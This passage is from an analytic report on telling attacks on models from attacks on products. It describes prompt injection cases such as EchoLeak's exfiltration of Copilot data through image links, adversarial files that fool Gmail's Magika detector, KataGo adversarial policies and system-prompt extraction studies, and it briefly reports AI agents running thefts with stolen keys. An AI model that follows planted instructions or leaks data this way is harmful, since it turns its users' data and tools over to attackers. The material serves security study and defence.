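Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. A file that the scoring component passes may still trigger another check when it runs, so Skylight's percentages apply to that component and are weaker evidence of how many of these files would have infected a protected computer. Cylance described the problem as manipulation of features that its model analysed, and its fix changed both the model and the code that reads files. Skylight had blamed the override, so the companies disagreed about which part of the product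 had failed.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an application's model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose the garden shop's assistant retrieves customer reviews to answer a question about spades, and a rival has posted a review containing a sentence that tells the assistant to recommend the rival's shop. The model's input is x = p + q + r, where p is the system prompt, q is the customer's question, r is the retrieved reviews, and the plus sign means joining text end to end.

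The shop's server can identify who wrote each part, but f_θ has no separate input for trusted text, so nothing in its calculation allows the review r to inform the answer while preventing r from changing the task. Putting markers between the parts and training the model to prioritize some of them make it less likely to follow instructions in the review, but do not guarantee that it won't.

According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), Nvidia security researcher Rebecca Lynch said at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 that many language models, if not all, have trouble telling prompts from data. Applications filter for malicious text at various points, but she showed that the filters can miss some of the places where it enters. Her examples included attacks on Microsoft Copilot and on PandasAI, an open-source tool for analysing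 data.

#### How it differs from a jailbreak

Simon Willison, the programmer who named "prompt injection" in 2022, argued in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people were confusing the two. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. By this definition, an application that never combines them isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, though users may still jailbreak its model.

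Willison thought the confusion was dangerous because the stakes differ. A jailbreak often results in an embarrassing screenshot, and a developer who expects the same from prompt injection may ignore it. But a successful injection can let an attacker use whatever data and tools the application has. If the shop's assistant can pay refunds and look up addresses, the attacker can too, within the limits that the shop's server enforces.

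Some attacks fit both descriptions. A customer who tells the model to ignore the thirty-day rule is putting untrusted text next to the shop's prompt and also trying to get the model to do something the shop told it to refuse. The planted review is a clearer case of prompt injection alone, because the customer asked an honest question and is one of the victims, while the attacker may never have used the chat.

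Security engineers call the planted review an indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives through a document or web page. The security team at the browser maker Brave found that several AI browsers, which read web pages for a user and can act on them, were vulnerable to this attack. In one variant, a screenshot contained instructions in text that the user could not see. The team, quoted by Willison, calls indirect injection "not an isolated issue, but a systemic challenge" for such browsers. A user who is logged in to a bank might lose money just by asking the browser to summarise a Reddit post.

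#### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website might look up an order by pasting a customer's surname into a database command. If the customer types a fragment of a command instead of a surname, the database may run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as a value, whatever characters it contains.

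The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. The comparison encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix, although a language model has no place to keep data separate from instructions. The NCSC preferred to compare the model to a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. It described language models as inherently confusable and thought that prompt injection might never have a complete fix. It therefore advised developers to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds, and to reconsider using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

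A low failure rate may not be enough to protect a product. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction only 1% of the time, and an attacker emails that instruction to 500 employees whose assistants read their email. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Identical emails may well succeed or fail together, which would lower this figure, but the attacker can vary the wording. Repeated attempts don't help against a database that receives the command separately from the customer's surname, because it never interprets the surname as a command.

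#### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacker sent the employee an ordinary email. If the employee then asked Copilot a question for which the email seemed relevant, private data could leave the company because five components failed in turn. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

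| Component | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Filter for injected instructions | It passed the email, which read as if its instructions were for the human recipient |
| Retrieval | It put a stranger's email into the same input as the company's private material |
| Model | It followed the email and wrote private data into a web address in its reply |
| Filter for outside links | It missed an address in a less common format |
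| Browser's list of permitted sites | It allowed a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker's server |

The address pointed to an image, so the browser requested it automatically when it displayed the reply and sent the private data with the request. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

Four of the five failures were in the product. If the link filter had recognised the format, the data would have stayed inside the company even though the model followed the email's instructions. The gap in the filter would also have been harmless on this occasion if the model had not followed them.

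#### A flaw in the application or in the model

Those who see prompt injection as a design flaw in the application can point out that the same model would have done no damage in a chat window with no mailbox, no private files and no images to load. Microsoft's developers chose to combine the model with all three. Rich Harang, who spoke alongside Lynch at Black Hat, told developers to assume the model is vulnerable when they design systems. He said, "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it," and added that everything a model produces after taking in malicious data is suspect. An application that followed this advice might let the assistant read a stranger's email but then deny it access to private files for the rest of that task.

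One argument for blaming the model is that an email assistant has to read email from strangers, and much of its value comes from combining messages with the employee's own files. A competent human secretary can read a letter demanding the company's accounts without sending them to the writer. The number of products affected also suggests a common cause. Brave's researchers found the weakness across AI browsers, and Lynch found it in office software and data analysis tools. These products have different developers, but all depend on a language model to determine which text to treat as instructions.

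The same sentence can be an order in one conversation and information in another, although both arguments tend to rely on instructions being recognisable as such. Suppose a customer uploads the assembly leaflet for a greenhouse and asks the assistant to work through its steps. The assistant should follow the leaflet's commands because the customer asked it to, but it should not follow the same commands in a stranger's review. The wording is identical, so the model needs information about where the text came from and what the user has authorised. If the application doesn't provide that information, the fault is at least partly in its design. If the application labels the review as untrusted and the provider trained the model to follow such labels, obeying the review is a failure of the model, as it was when the assistant broke the thirty-day rule.

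The company that builds the application has to act before the disagreement is settled. It usually rents the model and can't retrain it, but it can decide which documents the model reads and which actions its own server allows. The design reading is therefore more useful to the garden shop. The provider, however, can change the model's parameters, and treating every injection as the customer's design flaw would hide a weakness that all the provider's customers share.

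### Ordinary software flaws

The thieves in Dragos's experiment needed no special knowledge of how models work. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a Schneier on Security essay that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier first published in May 2020, predicts that most attackers won't need it either. Researchers had printed a plastic turtle that a classifier misclassified as a gun. Schneier asked what would happen if somebody instead broke into the system and swapped the labels "turtle" and "gun". The software would not detect the swap, which would remain possible even if the classifier correctly identified every altered turtle.

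Schneier bases his argument on an analogy with cryptography. Academics spend years looking for mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, but attackers mostly get round encryption through the computers, programs and people around it. Even ciphers that academics call broken can remain usable, because breaking the mathematics repeatedly is harder than breaking into the machine. Machine learning also runs as software on networked computers, so he expected that someone who wanted to steal a model would find it easier to hack the computer that stores it than to reconstruct it from its answers to carefully chosen questions.

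Schneier said the analogy has limits, calling machine learning a "sloppy misunderstood mess" compared with cryptography. An attacker who sends crafted inputs to a machine learning system is using its normal interface, which is safer for the attacker than hacking a network and may be easier to repeat against many targets. Language models have made these limits more important. Making the turtle took expertise in optimisation, whereas a planted review takes only a few sentences of plain English. EchoLeak's attacker could send the email without first breaking into anything. Schneier also expected the model to stop being the weakest link as the science matured, but five years later Rando and colleagues saw little sign that it had matured.

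In recent incidents, attackers have used the ordinary method of stealing credentials. Microsoft (2026) describes the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway, a server that passes a company's requests to its model providers and can hold the keys for them. The attackers' code searched the server's settings for words such as "token" and "password" and sent what it found to a machine they controlled. Amazon reported a month-long campaign, from October to November 2026, in which attackers took keys from AI applications exposed on the web. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, they used the stolen keys to access the language models that ran further thefts. The attackers' records named hundreds of targets, not all of which were necessarily breached.

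None of this measures what proportion of attacks go through ordinary software. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security company GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions on a decoy AI system between October 2025 and January 2026. Some visitors asked harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find out which model was answering. But GreyNoise made the decoy look like a carelessly exposed server, so it attracted people who were looking for one. It had no customer mailboxes, so it could not record attacks made through malicious emails.

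Counts of known vulnerabilities have a similar bias. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 876 vulnerabilities under "AI model security", 14.4% of its total, but the category covers the software that serves and runs models. Such catalogues mainly record software flaws, and a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions rarely has its own entry. Even EchoLeak is catalogued as a vulnerability in Copilot, the product.

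*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attempts to break deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. The researchers had full access to the systems, and the vulnerabilities they found often came from the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models. In one kind of failure, a model that should have stopped an invalid input let it through, and the models after it then had to process data they were not built to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed such errors.

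This supports Schneier's warning about the weakest link, although he wrote about unpatched programs and insecure networks, which any web shop might have. The logic that combines two classifiers here exists only because the product contains classifiers, and conventional security reviewers might not question it. Evtimov and colleagues tested the systems with privileged access, so their results show which flaws the systems had, but not which ones criminals would have found. The researchers do say that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than carefully computed adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

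The same tests showed that a product can make a vulnerable model harder to attack. Altered physical objects that fooled a vision model in one frame of a video often failed in the next, so a product could treat rapidly changing answers as a warning sign. Attackers also seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop responding after several wrong inputs. For the garden shop, that would mean locking out a customer who keeps trying new stories to get a refund. This would help much less against an attacker who sends one email to each of 500 employees, because each assistant would receive only one attempt.

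## How to tell the two kinds of attack apart

Anyone with a reasonably full account of an attack can use five tests to decide whether it was on the model or on the product around it. The tests cover where the attacker enters, which flaw the attack needs, which asset it harms, where a fix would work, and whether the attack still works with a different model or product. The tests sometimes give conflicting results, in which case the attack is on the model in one sense but not in another.

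### The five tests

The entry test identifies where the attacker gets in. A customer who types a story into the garden shop's chat reaches the model through its input x, and so does a rival who plants a review. Someone who guesses the dashboard password gets in through the shop's accounts. Entry is often easiest to establish because servers keep logs, but it explains little about what went wrong. For example, the photograph that becomes a rifle when the product shrinks it also arrives as ordinary input, yet the model labels the shrunken image correctly.

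The flaw test identifies the flaws an attack needed to succeed. A component's flaw was necessary if the attack would have failed had that component worked as intended and everything else stayed the same. Several flaws can be necessary, as those in the link filter and the model were in EchoLeak. The result applies only to the route the attacker took. If the date of the shop's sale is also in an unprotected file on its web server, an attacker could still find it there after the model is fixed.

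The asset test classifies an attack by what it harms. If a thief breaks into the provider's server and copies the parameters, the asset is the model, even though it made no mistake and received no unusual input. If a customer talks the model into promising a refund, the asset is the shop's money, and the parameters are unchanged.

The repair test identifies where a change would stop the attack, which may not be where the flaw is. Allowing thirty messages an hour is not a mistake, but lowering the limit to five would hinder a customer whose stories succeed once in twenty attempts. Sometimes the flaw itself can't be fixed. With prompt injection, for example, the shop may have to restrict the model's access to data instead.

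The swap test consists of two experiments. One moves the model to another product, and the other puts a different model into the same product.

| | Attack works on another model | Attack fails on another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack works in another product** | It uses something that many models share | It belongs to this model |
| **Attack fails in another product** | It belongs to this product | It needs this combination |

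The result is often a rate instead of a yes or no, and it depends on which alternative the tester chooses. The tester also has to decide whether "works" means that the model gives the wrong output or that someone suffers the harm.

The next table applies the tests to four attacks on the garden shop and its provider.

| Attack | Entry | Necessary flaw | Asset | Repair | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
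| Odd characters make the assistant call a hedge trimmer safe for toddlers | Model's input | Model | Customers' safety | Retraining, or a filter for odd characters | Belongs to this model |
| A rival guesses a password and edits the system prompt | Accounts | Accounts | Shop's advice | Accounts | Belongs to this product |
| A thief copies the parameters from a server | Server | Server | Model | Server | Belongs to this product |
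| A planted review makes the assistant recommend a rival | Model's input, through retrieval | Model, and arguably the shop's design | Shop's sales | Either | Works on many models, in products that read strangers' text |

The theft of the parameters is an attack on the model only by the asset test, while the hedge trimmer string is one by every test except that. Both can correctly be called attacks on the model, but which test matters depends on why someone is asking. An investigator wants to know the entry point. A shop thinking of changing providers should care most about the swap test, because changing won't help if the attack works on every model. Outsiders can run this test less often than the others, since they rarely have a second copy of the product.

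### Magika and the Gmail scanners

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first runs a fast check for signs of known malware. If that finds none, file-type detectors identify the attachment's file type, and Gmail passes it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of a file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and gives a probability for each of 113 file types.

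If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, Gmail may send it to the scanner for Windows programs. The PDF scanner then never receives the file, so the attacker doesn't have to fool it, which would be much harder.

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail used the same ones. Nasr and colleagues, who did this work at Google with the Gmail team's permission, confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the published version's. An outsider could therefore compute gradients on a downloaded copy and prepare a file without querying Gmail. Such an attacker would have white-box access to the model but know much less about the rest of the product.

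The researchers looked for bytes they could change without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive, in seven common formats. By changing at most 13 bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes they always succeeded. When they ignored whether the file would still open, they needed only five bytes to reach 90%. They checked that the malicious code still ran only for the files in their Gmail demonstration. For the other files, they assumed it did because the bytes they changed should not affect it.

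#### From a wrong label to a delivered file

The 90% is a success rate against Magika. For the whole pipeline, suppose that a file has passed the check for known malware. Let m be the probability that Gmail sends it to the wrong scanner, a the probability that the wrong scanner misses it, and b the probability that the right scanner would have missed it. The file gets through with probability

m·a + (1 − m)·b.

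Suppose m is 0.9, a is 0.8 and b is 0.1. Only the value for m is close to a measured figure. The file then gets through 73% of the time. But m doesn't depend only on Magika. Nasr and colleagues found that a file whose name ends in ".pdf" appeared to go to the PDF scanner whatever its contents looked like. For such a file, m would be close to 0 and the file would get through about 10% of the time, even if Magika got every file wrong. The pipeline's failure rate can also be higher than Magika's, because a correctly labelled file may still get past the right scanner.

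To show that the full attack was possible, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect. They altered it to fool both Magika and an older kind of file-type detector, and removed ".pdf" from its name. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. A file with no extension may not open on the recipient's computer, but this one opened on a version of Ubuntu Linux. The test proves that the route existed, but one file isn't enough to estimate a success rate for the pipeline.

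#### The defence

Nasr and colleagues then tried to make Magika harder to fool. Training a private copy from different random starting values helped a little. An attacker who built files against one substitute model fooled the private copy 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, and could succeed much more often by building files that fooled several substitutes. Training on altered files made the model more resistant, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen-byte changes.

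The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model, using a single round of AES, a standard encryption method. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

The attacker who succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes had the target's exact parameters, while the one who succeeded 20% of the time with 50 bytes had only substitutes, so part of the improvement comes from what the attacker no longer knows. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the defended model could still fool it. They were trying to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the pipeline, and a secret key is a normal way to protect a system. The 20% figure is a fair estimate for an attacker who relies on substitutes,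 but it doesn't show how well the defended model would resist attack if its parameters leaked.

By the entry test, this attack enters at the model's input, through an attachment. It required both Magika's error and Gmail's reliance on Magika for certain file types. That reliance was a flaw because Magika's developers had never claimed that it could withstand attack and had publicly invited people to send them adversarial examples. The asset was the recipient's computer. The repair changed both the preprocessing and the parameters. In the swap test, a retrained model resisted most of the files built for a single substitute model, so much of the attack depended on particular parameters. If someone used the original Magika to sort a folder of old documents, the altered PDF would still get the wrong label, but the only harm would be a misplaced file.

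### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint sells a product that filters companies' email. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records a problem in versions up to September 2019. The product wrote scores from one of its classifiers into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Someone could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and use the copy to find out how to write emails that would score well.

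Outsiders don't normally see the headers of email that a company receives, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how a sender could. If the product accepted a message for an address that didn't exist, a later mail server might return it to the sender with the scores still in the header. The sender then had an input and the model's output for it, and could repeat this with as many messages as the servers would return.

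This is two attacks, and the test results differ between them. The asset in the first, model extraction, is the model, but the necessary flaw was in the product, which disclosed the scores. It is hardly a flaw in the classifier that its scores depend on its input, since that is true of any useful classifier. In the swap test, replacing the classifier would not have stopped the leak, because the new classifier's scores would have been in the header too. Putting the original classifier in a product without the header would have stopped this leak.

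In the second attack, the attacker uses the copy to write an email that the real classifier scores too favourably. This email is an adversarial example in the sense used in the PDF experiments, and it depends on a flaw in the classifier. Removing the header would make such emails harder to find, but any already found would keep their good scores. They might also work against another product that used the same classifier.

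Proofpoint said customers could change their configuration to turn on a feature that rejects mail for unknown recipients, and to stop the product from writing the header, and it recommended these changes. It rated the severity as low. It said that the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block anything, that the classifier dealt only with spam, not viruses, and that most customers also used a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint was defending its own product, but its argument is relevant for the same reason as the file extension in Gmail. A researcher can copy one score very accurately without learning how to get a malicious email delivered, and the NIST entry mentions delivery only as the attacker's goal.

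The entry classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a category from a standard list of software weaknesses. That label fits neither the exposed scores nor the copying of the classifier, which is another reason to be wary of using such catalogues to count attacks on models.

### KataGo and the scoring rule

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

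KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. It has two main parts. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and search software uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue before it picks a move. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. In this report's terms, the network is the model and the search is part of the product.

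In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It learned to take one corner of the board and scatter a few weak stones across the area KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against the network without search, though human amateurs beat the adversary easily. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

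#### The critics' case

Many Go players were unimpressed. When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead (certain to be captured if play continued) and remove them before counting. The researchers instead used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers can score automatically. Under these rules, dead stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. A human referee would have given KataGo the game. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on a Go server's forum, one player complained that the researchers had "just beat the server, or the ruleset". On this view, the flaw the attack needed was outside KataGo. One commenter in another thread, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, even thought KataGo deserved praise for playing as people would want it to.

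Wang replied in that thread that KataGo had trained under the same rules and called the result "a genuine exploit of the KataGo policy network". The network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had turned off the options that make KataGo pass earlier to please human opponents. A critic pointed out that the training rules had one exception, under which KataGo did not need to capture dead stones inside certain areas. But the exception covers only areas enclosed by stones that the opponent could not capture even with many moves in a row. The areas in the published games didn't qualify, and the critic withdrew the claim that the attack depended on a difference in rules.

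A better objection was that the network is meant to suggest moves for the search to examine, and people seldom use KataGo with so little search. An early abstract, quoted in the OGS thread, reported that the attack won more than 80% of games against KataGo with 64 visits. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reportedly could not reproduce the premature pass with even a tiny amount of search. *Pass attack*, a later page by the researchers, says the attack works only up to about 8 visits. At that level, the adversary won 88% of games, but only when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. It won 15% when it used an approximation that needed less computation.

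Wang was therefore right that the network had a flaw under the rules it was trained on, and the critics were right that this flaw did not make the program people used fail. The swap test distinguishes the two claims, because the attack beats the network alone but stops working when the same network is in a product that does a modest amount of search.

#### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that stopped it from passing while passing could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the rule also kept KataGo from passing in standoffs where passing is the right move because whoever moves first loses stones. One newly trained adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It beat KataGo with the rule and lost to KataGo without it, which shows that this flaw was in the added code and not in the network.

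Another adversary exploits a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Losing so many stones is disastrous under any rules. This adversary wasn't relying on the added rule, since it won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo without that rule at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players.

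The cyclic attack changed critics' minds. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* called it "like a redemption story", and another soon captured a ring of stones by hand against a KataGo bot that was using little search. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

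Wu had meanwhile begun to retrain KataGo. According to *Early adversarial training*, about 0.1% of its practice games from December 2022 onward started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The retrained network beat the original adversary, but the adversary began to win again after the researchers trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work, adds a figure for the December 2023 network with more search.

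| KataGo's network | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Passing | None | 99.9% |
| 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, retrained | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

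The rates don't form a simple trend, because the adversaries had different opponents and different amounts of training. The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, and at that setting KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on fast home computers. Still, the table shows that search made the attack harder but didn't stop it, and that retraining protected KataGo mainly against attacks it had already seen.

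Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, again by capturing rings. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In one of the new attacks, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, and giving away the stones would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule, so the old complaint about technicalities doesn't seem to apply here.

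#### A flaw that many programs share

Wu believes the cyclic flaw is in what the networks have learned. He wrote as "lightvector" in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he had tested several other Go programs in 2020 or 2021 and found the same misjudgement of ring-shaped groups in all of them. He suspected the cause was the networks' design, in which information about a group spreads across the board one step at a time and may go wrong when the group forms a loop. When RobertJasiek asked how he could know this, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" and explained that he had mostly edited positions by hand and watched how the network's predictions changed.

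Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network not built around such local steps. *Vision transformer* reports that the program was still vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. The researchers now suspect the cause is self-play, in which all these programs learn by playing against themselves. A program that faces only its own style of play may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

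In the swap test, the cyclic attack still works when KataGo's network gets more search, and it also works on other programs, though how well depends on who is attacking. Without further training, the adversary that Wang and colleagues had built for KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players who understood the idea used it to beat several Go programs. An adversary's exact moves may therefore be specific to one set of parameters even when many networks share the weakness they exploit.

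### Where the model ends

The argument over KataGo's search raises an objection to all five tests, that someone has to decide where the model ends and the product begins. A language model's parameters depend on a particular tokeniser and usually on a chat template, the format software uses to join the system prompt and messages and mark who wrote each one. A provider may also run a filter on every request, so no customer reaches the model without it. If a critic counts that filter as part of the model, the same attack becomes a failure of the model instead of a failure of the product.

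The size of an attack can depend on whether it is measured against the model's input or the whole file. A thirteen-byte change affects 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, which is an ordinary size for an adversarial change. The same change affects about 0.0003% of a five-megabyte attachment, which makes the model sound extremely fragile. The second percentage is so small mainly because the software around the network ignores most of the file.

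One reply to the objection is that people may draw the boundary wherever they like as long as they state it. This settles some disputes. For example, if everyone accepts that the passing attack beats KataGo's network but fails against the network with ordinary search, the only remaining dispute is which of the two should be called "KataGo".

Stating what counts as the model doesn't make results comparable, however. Suppose one company counts its filter as part of the model and reports that 2% of attacks succeed, while another leaves its filter out and reports 20%. If each filter stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the two models are equally vulnerable, and so are the two products. Readers can't correct for the difference in what was counted unless the companies also report what share of attacks their filters stop.

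A provider that is free to choose the boundary between model and product can also choose it after seeing the result. It could count a filter as part of the model when advertising the model as robust, then as part of the product when the filter fails. Each claim might be true and state its boundary clearly, but together they would mislead. To prevent this, the provider would have to fix the boundary before testing and keep to it afterwards.

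Some boundaries also suit the swap test better than others, because moving a model to another product means moving whatever it needs as well. This suggests a less arbitrary rule, which is that a part belongs with the model if removing it or replacing it with another of the same kind stops the parameters from working as trained.

| Part | Do the parameters still work as trained without this particular part? | Side of the boundary |
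|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | No | Model |
| Gmail's secret scrambling | No | Model |
| Chat template | Often less well | Unclear |
| System prompt | Yes | Product |
| Filter on every request | Yes | Product |
| KataGo's search | Yes, at the level of a top-100 European player | Product |

The word "particular" is needed because a developer can sometimes change the preprocessing and keep the same parameters, for example by switching to a safer image scaling method. Gmail can't replace its secret key and keep the same parameters, because its private model was trained on bytes scrambled with that key. By this rule, Gmail's defence changed the model, even though part of the defence is a few lines of preprocessing code.

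The rule doesn't settle whether a chat template is part of the model, because models can depend on their templates to different degrees. A system prompt's status can also be unclear if the provider trained the model with that particular prompt always in place. The rule excludes filters from the model, which some people will find odd when no customer can avoid the filter. An evaluator who wants to know what customers can do should still attack the product with its filter in place, and report the result as one about the product.

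The choice of boundary between model and product also doesn't affect who can repair each part. If the garden shop counts its system prompt as part of the model, it can still rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, but it has to ask the provider to retrain the parameters.

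## Extracting a hidden system prompt

The garden shop's system prompt is part of the product, but the model receives it as input every time it answers a customer. Prompt extraction means recovering a hidden prompt, usually by getting the model to repeat it. A rival who does this in February learns that the shop's sale starts on 1 March, and doesn't have to guess a password or break into a server. Whether the rival has attacked the model depends partly on whether the prompt was secret and whether the extracted text was the actual prompt, which studies of extraction don't always establish.

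### Why a prompt can leak

The shop's server sends the whole system prompt with every message, so the text the rival wants is always in the model's input. Language models are good at reproducing their input, because users often need them to quote a contract or translate a letter. An instruction to keep the prompt confidential is only more text in the same input, and the model may not follow it.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked inside models to see why confidentiality instructions fail. When a model picks its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token influences the choice. They found that in successful attacks, attention shifted from the confidentiality instruction to the attacker's request during the first part of the reply. One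 reason is that the model turns raw scores into weights with an exponential function, which magnifies small differences. If the request scores one point above the instruction, it gets about 2.7 times the weight, and at three points above, it gets about 20 times.

### Tests with known prompts

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) made an early systematic measurement of prompt extraction in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They gave 11 models known prompts so that they could check every result. The prompts came from machine-written task instructions, the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and a public list of role descriptions. The attack used five handwritten queries and 100 paraphrases of them, and cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4.

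They scored the results in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the true prompt to appear in the attacker's guess. An approximate match required the guess to contain at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Averaged over the three sources, exact matches ranged from 43% to 74% depending on the model, and approximate matches from 68% to 95%. The attacks extracted 86% of GPT-4's prompts by the approximate measure. GPT-4 and some of the other models mark where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, but this did not prevent extraction.

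A real attacker can't compare a guess with the true prompt, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to estimate whether a guess was right. It relied mainly on whether many different queries produced the same text, because the target model is less likely to have invented text that keeps recurring. When this estimator was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for all but one of the models they plotted. They could check this because they had the true prompts, and each of the models had a prompt to leak.

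### When nobody knows the true prompt

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested. An automated agent had 20 attempts at each model and chose among 28 techniques based on what had worked so far. For most of these models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with, so they compared the model's answers with one another. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely two lists matched. An extraction counted as successful if the average score was at least 0.7.

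They chose that threshold after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The lowest of the 41 final scores was 0.715, and a stricter threshold changes the result a great deal.

| Agreement required | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 46.3% |

Even strong agreement between answers may not mean that a system prompt has been extracted. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their method with two answers that score 0.891. In both, the model names the company that made it, lists helpfulness, safety and honesty as its principles, and mentions that it refuses illegal requests. A model trained to behave this way could give both answers without having a system prompt. The researchers classified 68% of their extractions as containing only basic identity and generic guidance of this kind. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases, and only xAI's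 Grok produced actual prompt text.

The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter's programming interface. A caller who uses such an interface directly, rather than through a chat website, usually supplies the system prompt and can leave it out. *Just Ask* does not establish that the 41 targets had hidden prompts. More than half were models with published parameters, and a hosting company can run such models without adding any text. The log for Claude Opus 4.5 records one attempt in which the model shared its principles but "denied verbatim document". That denial would have been truthful if there was no document.

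Some of the answers also look more like they came from training than from a prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on the technique. A company is unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to training data that contained other models' output. That is plausible, but it means at least part of what they recovered didn't come from a system prompt.

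Zheng and colleagues defend agreement as a measure using cases where the true prompt is known. Their extraction from Grok scored 0.89 against the prompt that xAI had published, and in tests with known prompts, agreement had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. This is decent evidence that consistent answers tend to be accurate when a prompt exists, but it doesn't establish what they mean when there may be no prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that for most targets their score measures agreement "rather than accuracy".

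#### What the defences achieved

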